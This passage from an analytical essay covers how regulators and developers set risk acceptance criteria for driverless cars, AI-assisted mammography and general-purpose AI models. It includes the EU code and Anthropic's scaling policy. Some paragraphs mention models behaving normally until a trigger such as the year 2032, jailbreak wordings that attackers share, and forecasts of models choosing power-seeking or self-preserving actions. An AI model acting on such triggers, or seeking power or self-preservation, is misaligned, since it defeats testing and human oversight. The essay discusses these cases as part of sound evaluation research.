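Koopman and Widen also want developers to follow the industry's own safety standards, including UL 4600. Because a new fleet has no meaningful record on deaths, they argue, confidence at launch has to come partly from sound engineering. Companies often reply that standards stifle innovation. Koopman and Widen answer that these standards require companies to analyze hazards but let them choose the technology. Waymo now has a large record on injuries, which weakens the argument somewhat in that case, but it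 still applies to new companies, major software changes and deaths. Koopman has a professional stake in UL 4600, and following a standard doesn't prove that a car is safe.

The list is hard to apply directly. "No increase in risk for pedestrians" needs a baseline and a confidence level before it can become a criterion, and a "vanishingly small" amount of negligent driving needs a numerical limit, such as one red-light violation per 100,000 signals. The list also includes ethical and equity concerns, which may belong in a public decision about the service rather than in a test of the vehicle.

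### Absence of unreasonable risk and the cost of delay

The two camps may partly be talking about different things. Waymo's safety researcher Francesca Favarò argued in *Exploring the Relationship Between “Positive Risk Balance” and “Absence of Unreasonable Risk”* (2021) that positive risk balance has two interpretations, and that people who confuse them misread each other's positions. The phrase can describe a goal for society, which only years of crash data can show has been met, or a calculation that a developer must complete before release. In Favarò's account, the two interpretations can complement each other, and both fit within a broader, non-prescriptive approach to safety assurance.

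On this view, a positive risk balance is evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk, but it doesn't replace that requirement. Waymo's release process works this way, since predicted collision rates are only one of its criteria. Either condition can also fail while the other holds. A fleet may have a low total risk but one intolerable behavior, or it may have no single unreasonable risk and still be no safer than human drivers in an unusually safe town.

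American regulators already focus mostly on individual behaviours. NHTSA's main tool is the recall, which it uses against a specific defect or dangerous behaviour. Koopman and Widen note that banning a whole vehicle for a poor overall crash rate would dramatically expand that approach. An American developer that relied only on a positive risk balance would therefore be preparing for a test that its regulator doesn't normally apply.

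The main objection to these extra conditions is that they may delay a system that prevents injuries. Koopman and Widen acknowledge this argument, which RAND made with its model of road deaths. Waymo's figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers, or 12 fewer a week at the fleet's present mileage. If a regulator suspended the whole service for a month over one recurring driving fault, and human drivers covered the same miles, there would be roughly 50 more injury crashes.

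That is a serious harm, but it comes from the suspension, not from the condition itself. A regulator can keep the cars running while it orders a repair, closes certain streets to them or stops the fleet from growing. The reply is also weaker before launch, when the 12 crashes a week are only a forecast. And the people who face extra risk from a bad habit may not be the people the fleet protects.

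### A hypothetical fleet that injures more pedestrians

In a hypothetical example, crashes involving human-driven cars injure 100 people over 50 million miles, 30 of them pedestrians. Crashes involving an automated fleet injure 60 people over the same distance, but 40 of them are pedestrians.

| | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 30 | 40 | 33% more |
| Everyone else | 70 | 20 | 71% fewer |
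| Total | 100 | 60 | 40% fewer |

The fleet easily meets a condition on the total. A regulator can be 95 per cent confident that its true injury rate is at least 25 per cent below the human one. A criterion with a condition for each group gives a different result:

> Over 50 million driverless miles, the fleet must show with 95 per cent confidence that it has lower rates of (1) total injuries, (2) injuries to people other than pedestrians, and (3) injuries to pedestrians than human drivers on the same streets at the same hours. If the fleet fails any condition, the regulator restricts it until the cause is corrected.

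If each injury is a separate event and the human rates are known, the Poisson model gives limits of 83 injuries in total, 56 for people other than pedestrians and 20 for pedestrians. The fleet is within the first two limits but far exceeds the third.

The third condition also makes it harder for a good fleet to pass. A fleet that reduces injuries by 40 per cent in both groups would average 18 pedestrian injuries and 42 others. It would meet the condition on the total more than 99 per cent of the time, but all three conditions only 72 per cent of the time. Nearly all the extra failures come from the pedestrian condition, because the same percentage reduction is harder to detect from 30 expected injuries than from 100.

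More driving solves this, but it can take a long time. To have an 80 per cent chance of proving an improvement, a fleet that is 40 per cent safer than human drivers needs to cover the distance over which human drivers would cause about 31 injuries of the relevant kind. For all injuries, that distance is 16 million miles. Pedestrians account for 30 per cent of injuries, so the condition for pedestrians needs 52 million miles. If cyclists accounted for 5 per cent, the condition for cyclists would need 314 million. At 4 million miles a week, the three tests would take 4 weeks, 13 weeks and 18 months. A developer that had to repeat them for every software update, as the European experts' recommendation implies, might never finish the cyclist test.

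A regulator can ease the pedestrian condition by shifting the burden of proof. The next table shows how often different fleets would pass if each drove the same 50 million miles.

| Pedestrian condition | Most injuries allowed | Fleet 40% safer for pedestrians | Fleet equal to human drivers | Fleet 33% more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven safer than human drivers | 20 | 73% | 4% | Under 1% |
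| Proven less than 20% more dangerous | 25 | 96% | 21% | Under 1% |
| Observed rate no higher than the human one | 30 | Over 99% | 55% | 6% |
| Not proven more dangerous | 39 | Over 99% | 95% | 48% |

The last condition hardly ever rejects a good fleet, but it would pass a fleet that is a third more dangerous to pedestrians about half the time. The example fleet fails even this condition, by a single injury. The second condition looks like the best choice for a first decision if the regulator expects real improvement, because it passes most fleets that are clearly safer for pedestrians and almost none that are clearly worse.

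Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers for each of ten separate groups, and each test had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding extra danger, the fleet would fail at least one test about 40 per cent of the time. A regulator could reserve formal limits for a few groups named in advance, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children. For smaller groups, it may not be possible to calculate a reliable crash rate, but investigators could look at individual crashes for a common cause. Police records may not even identify some groups, such as people with a particular skin tone or some disabilities.

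Rejecting the example fleet outright would prevent 10 injuries to pedestrians but allow 50 more to other people over the next 50 million miles. A better response would start by finding out where the pedestrian injuries happened. If 25 of the 40 were on a few crowded streets late at night, the regulator could close those streets to the fleet at those hours and keep most of the benefit. Nothing suggests that Waymo's record has this problem, since its reported reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians is larger than its reduction in injury crashes overall.

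### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled the collision-response software in 950 cars the following month, and in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

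A net-risk criterion would almost certainly have missed this. Cruise had driven only a few million driverless miles. At Waymo's average baseline, human drivers would have about one crash causing serious injury or death over 5 million miles, so one such crash wouldn't be enough to tell a dangerous fleet from an ordinary one. A count of at-fault crashes might have excluded it, because another driver started the crash.

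Koopman argues that the car was negligent twice. It accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk when it could have predicted that the other car would hit her, and it moved again with her underneath. The second failure would break a simple rule that a car must not move after a collision until it has established that nobody is under it. An engineer can test that rule on a track with a dummy. The misleading information needs a different condition, because every criterion in a safety case depends on the company reporting honestly.

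### The stopped school buses

American traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. Austin's school district reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, and in December the company recalled its software to correct the behaviour.

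The regulator acted on repeated dangerous behaviour, although no child had been hurt. These incidents add nothing to a count of injuries, so Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would look the same whether its cars passed one stopped bus or a thousand, until one of them hit a child. Koopman and Widen had published a very similar case, about an imaginary fleet, almost two years earlier.

A comparison with human behaviour might not have caught it either. Surveys of school-bus drivers by America's state directors of pupil transportation suggest that people pass stopped buses illegally tens of millions of times a year. A criterion that allowed Waymo to do so at the same rate as people could have excused conduct that is illegal for everyone. An absolute limit, such as no illegal passes in 3,000 varied encounters on a track and in simulation, would be stricter and easier to test. By the zero-event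 rule, meeting that limit would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, if the test encounters were representative.

The recall let Waymo keep operating, so passengers kept the benefit of its lower crash rate. But the Austin district reported more illegal passes after Waymo had changed the software. When a company says it has fixed a behaviour, the case should stay open until the new version has passed a test of that behaviour.

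### California's freeway bar

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

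Here too, counting injuries would have revealed no problem. Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes can't be applied here either, because its baseline excludes freeways. A net-risk criterion written separately for freeways would need its own mileage and baseline, and it still couldn't reveal a problem until crashes occurred.

California restricted Waymo's cars only on freeways, where the failures happened, and the cars kept running on city streets. If human drivers crash more on those freeway trips than Waymo's cars would have, the restriction causes some harm, but nobody has published a freeway record that would show how much. A criterion for lifting the restriction could require the cars to recognise closures and obey police in a set number of tests, followed by a limited return with monitoring.

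These events all came to light because someone saw a car do something strange. A fleet could have 30 per cent more injury crashes than human drivers, all of them collisions at junctions that look too ordinary to prompt an investigation. Behavioural rules and recalls could easily miss that fleet, and a regulator would find it only by comparing crash rates.

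## Applying the same steps to medical AI and general-purpose models

Testers of driverless cars have to build the human baseline from crash records, because fleets and human drivers cover different miles. Medical researchers can often avoid that work by randomly choosing which patients are examined with the AI's help. General-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are harder to test than driverless cars or medical AI, because no group of people does the same mix of work and there is no obvious unit of use equivalent to the mile.

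### A control group for breast screening

Swedish researchers ran the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial inside a public screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other group, an AI program scored each mammogram and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising radiologists' work and didn't test whether the AI could do that work alone.

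Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups and later excluded 19. Because the assignment was random, age, health and place of residence should differ between the groups only by chance. The median ages were 53.8 and 53.7. The researchers did not have to adjust the baseline for location or time of day, as testers must for a taxi fleet.

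The main harm was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Counting only the cancers found at screening could have been misleading, because a program that flagged many harmless growths would have scored well. Interval cancer is also an imperfect measure, because some of these cancers grow after the mammogram, when no reader could have seen them. They dilute any difference between the groups, as unavoidable crashes do in driving. Interval cancers also take time to appear, and the final results came out in early 2026, three years after the last woman joined.

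The protocol set a non-inferiority margin of 20 per cent, so AI-supported reading would pass if the researchers could rule out an increase of that size in interval cancers. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes, and the numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

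| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

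AI-supported reading passed narrowly. A standard approximation reproduces the published confidence interval from the two groups' counts of interval cancers. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the approximation gives an upper limit of 1.21, and AI-supported reading would have failed even with 10 per cent fewer interval cancers than the control group.

The evidence on detection is stronger. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening round or later, and some might never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, is hopeful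 about the extra detections because most were small, invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

### Who might reject the margin

A 20 per cent increase over the control group's rate would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. The main argument for accepting that risk is that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, so a health service short of radiologists could screen women who would otherwise wait.

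A woman whose mammograms are already read by two radiologists might reject this trade-off, because she would bear the extra risk while the health service saved time. A country with plenty of radiologists would also have less reason to accept it. Where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, as in Korea's national programme, the margin would be measured from the wrong baseline.

Women at higher risk could object that the margin applies only to the overall result. The trial's results for them are reassuring. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1 per cent with AI and 60 per cent without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). But these were secondary results with no pass mark of their own, so a poor figure for this group wouldn't have changed the trial's main conclusion.

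Another reason for caution is that the margin compounds when it is reused. If a new system may be up to 20 per cent worse than two radiologists, and its successor up to 20 per cent worse than the new system, the successor could be 44 per cent worse than the radiologists. A regulator can prevent this by measuring every later system against the original control group's performance.

Software changes raise the same problem in medicine as in driving. The randomised MASAI trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, and both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. The newer version therefore looks at least as good, but a hospital that installs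 it is relying on a comparison of scores and not on the randomised trial.

MASAI also does not show what happens when AI replaces a radiologist. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, had AI and radiologists read the same mammograms. According to the systematic review, AI with one radiologist detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many (interval 0.93 to 1.04). Both results were non-inferior for detection, but the trials were designed to answer different questions, and the review advises against using its pooled estimate.

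Testers also don't need a control group if they set absolute limits. In 2018, researchers published the trial of IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. They had set the pass marks in advance at 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity, and the system scored 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. A result is easy to check against fixed limits, but it doesn't show whether an eye doctor examining the same patients would have done better.

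### Substitutes for the human driver and the mile

Screening has a clear unit of exposure, one woman screened. A general-purpose model may answer a one-line question or spend hours changing a company's software, and each can count as one query. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake once in 100,000 actions. If each task takes one action, one task in 100,000 goes wrong, but if each takes 1,000 actions, about one in 100 goes wrong. Under a criterion expressed in queries, the risk per query would grow as people gave the model longer tasks, so the developer should state a separate limit for each kind of use.

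The human comparison needs a substitute as well.

| Substitute | What testers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | The model's and experts' scores on the same tasks | The tasks may not resemble real use |
| Uplift trial | People's success at a task with and without the model | Volunteers can attempt only harmless stand-ins for a dangerous task |
| Existing tools | The model and what people can already use, such as search engines | The standard slips as the tools improve |

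Expert baselines are common but often poorly described. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests in which models answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. The omission matters because if experts score 60 per cent in ten minutes and 85 per cent in an hour, a model that scores 70 per cent beats them only under the shorter limit.

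*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for developers to describe any human baseline, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. If there is none, they should explain why and provide another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

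In tests of dangerous knowledge, it is a bad result if the model beats the experts. A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards therefore benefits if the experts score highly, whereas a carmaker benefits from a poor human baseline. The developer also benefits if the model does badly, for example because the testers wrote clumsy prompts, so a regulator has to check that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability.

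An uplift trial measures something closer to the harm. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one, and let only one group use the model. Suppose 8 of 40 volunteers succeed with a search engine and 12 of 40 succeed with the model. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true increase of 26 percentage points. The developer should have to rule out an increase above a stated tolerance, as with a small taxi fleet.

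Average uplift can also hide gains among skilled people, who may be the most likely to cause a catastrophe. If the model helped only the two most capable volunteers, the average would hardly change.

Comparing a model with existing tools ensures that it isn't marked down for giving information that anyone can find. But the baseline can drift, as it can in repeated non-inferiority trials, because each release becomes an existing tool in the next comparison. If each release may help an attacker 10 per cent more than the best tool already available, seven releases can nearly double the help without any of them failing the test.

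### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 queries and sees no dangerous answers. By the zero-event rule used for fatal crashes, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. If people send the model 100 million queries a day, it could give up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need 300 million test queries without a dangerous answer.

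Even that calculation holds only if the test queries are a random sample of what people will ask. If 1 per cent of real queries belong to a type that the test left out, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, it will fail 1,000 times a day. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave the extreme example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

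Adversarial users break the assumption deliberately. Other drivers rarely try to make a driverless car crash, but many people try to get forbidden answers from a chatbot. If a trick works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who tries it 30,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That person may then publish the wording that worked, and thousands of others can copy it. The failure rate then depends on what attackers have learned, which the original test couldn't measure.

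### Forecasting rare behaviours

A yes-or-no test wastes information, because two prompts that both produced safe answers may have been very different distances from failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that difference to predict failures that haven't happened yet. Most of the team worked at the American AI company Anthropic, and they tested its models. Their method has five steps:

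1. Collect a sample of prompts, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each prompt, estimate *p*, the probability that the model's answer would be harmful. Engineers can generate many answers and count, or calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest.
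4. Fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The line comes from extreme value theory, which traffic researchers also use to predict crashes from near misses. Along this line, the number of zeros in the odds shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this imaginary example, tests show that the worst prompt in 100 has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The zeros fall by a third, from six to four, and the forecast continues that pattern.

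| Prompts | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Small risks can also add up across many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

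To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts did so in 72 per cent.

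Most of those forecasts estimated the chance that the model would produce one exact harmful text. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers counted any answer containing a key term, such as a necessary ingredient, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast fairly accurately whether instructions from a business using the model might lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, although the model was only answering multiple-choice questions.

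These errors would be too large for a criterion with a precise limit, but a developer could still use the forecasts to decide which risks need more work before release. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for use up to about 1,000 times as large as the sample, while going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million queries a day is a 100,000-fold increase. They also drew the test and later prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't learn from failure. The method therefore addresses the scale of use but not unfamiliar prompts or adaptive attackers.

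In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often a small model misbehaves using only a thirtieth as many answers. They mixed the model with a less safe variant of itself, in which the harmful behaviour is more common. The same saving would reduce the 300 million queries above to 10 million, which is still a large test for a single behaviour. Hilton argues that studying a model's internal workings is more promising than sampling its answers, but the experiments by Hilton's team used very small models of one to four layers.

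After release, a popular model receives 100 million queries in a day, so its developer gathers usage data much faster than a taxi company whose fleet builds up miles slowly. But a dangerous answer is harder to notice than a serious crash, which leaves wreckage and a police report. Suppose one answer in a million is dangerous, and an automatic monitor catches them all but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. It will flag about 100,000 answers a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A failure-rate criterion for staying in use would have to specify who reviews the flagged answers and how many they must check.

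### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

European law has made some developers state what risk they will accept. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The Commission published the code in 2025 and has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

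For each risk, a developer that signs the code must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must explain why its criteria keep risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for problems such as weak testing or users getting around safeguards. It may release the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

But the developer chooses the limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that setting the criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The timing weakens that protection, because a developer has until two weeks before putting the model on the market to confirm its framework, and by then it may already know many of the test results. It can also update the framework later if it records what changed and why.

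The code lets a developer express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. It also uses a comparison with existing tools in one place, where it exempts a developer from its security commitment for a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but the exemption will cover stronger models as downloadable models improve.

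Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make developers disclose these choices without dictating them. This would help outsiders compare companies but wouldn't stop a company from openly choosing a lenient limit.

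The code is more specific about responsibility, requiring developers to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, adds a detailed checklist for assigning them. A regulator can then find out who in the company applied the rule, even if the limit is vague.

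### Anthropic's policy as an example

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and the company's website still listed it as current in December. It links capability levels to the safeguards they call for. When a model reaches a level, its developer should be able to make a "strong argument" that the danger is under control, but reaching the level doesn't by itself mean that the model fails.

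One threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. A developer whose model reaches it should argue that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't give that phrase a number, so one reviewer might consider a 5 per cent increase significant while another might accept a doubling.

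The threshold for new kinds of weapons has a clearer baseline. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from drifting, as it does when developers compare each model with the last one.

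Anthropic's most measurable threshold is for automating AI research, where it can use its own staff as the human baseline. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also reaches it if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is probably one of the reasons. At double speed, a measure of capability that would normally grow 9-fold in a year would grow about 81-fold. Anthropic still has to judge how much of the acceleration came from automation.

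The company wrote the third version of the policy partly because it no longer wanted to promise safeguards regardless of what competitors did. The policy now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, considers honesty about such limits better than commitments the company wouldn't keep. For a tester, though, the change means that the stricter recommendations carry no consequence for a developer that falls short of them.

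The table shows how far each document fills the eight blanks.

| Blank | EU code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Listed systemic risks, plus others the developer identifies | Catastrophes, such as those caused by weapons or AI sabotage |
| Exposure | Open | Open |
| Baseline | Mostly open | Clear for new weapons and AI research, otherwise vague |
| Operating conditions | Foreseeable uses of the model | Use of its products, theft and internal use |
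| Margin | An "appropriate" safety margin of no fixed size | No "significant" increase in likelihood |
| Confidence and power | No required level | A "strong argument" |
| Protected groups | No separate limits | No separate limits |
| Decision rule | No release unless the developer finds the risks acceptable | The company judges whether the benefits justify the risks |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows the policy in use. Two of its main claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) is "low", and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". One reader could take "very unlikely" to mean one in 100 and another could take it to mean one in 10,000, so both could accept the claim even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100.

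Other developers' thresholds also trigger safeguards instead of a ban. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had started rewriting its framework in August, after Astra came close to that level. New evidence can justify revising a criterion, but if a developer does so while a model is approaching the limit, outsiders need to see how that model would have fared under the old version.

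A developer could fill more of the blanks. The following criterion is hypothetical and covers only one risk.

> A trial compares two groups of 200 science graduates on a harmless stand-in for weapons work. One group uses the model, and the other uses search engines and the best AI models of 2023. The trial must show with 95 per cent confidence that the first group's success rate is less than 10 percentage points above the second's. An outside laboratory sets the task and marks the results without knowing who used the model. A model that fails may be released only with safeguards that allow it to pass a repeat of the trial.

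If a fifth of the comparison group succeeds, a model that gives no extra help has about an 80 per cent chance of passing. A model that raises the success rate by 5 percentage points passes about a third of the time, and one that raises it by 10 points passes 5 per cent of the time.

The margin is the weak point, because success at the stand-in task is only a small part of making a weapon. Someone has to estimate how a difference of 10 percentage points in the trial would change the chance of a real attack. If even 1 percentage point is too much, the trial would need nearly 20,000 volunteers in each group. No developer is likely to recruit that many qualified people for each new model, so the decision would again depend on expert argument about the steps that the trial can't measure.
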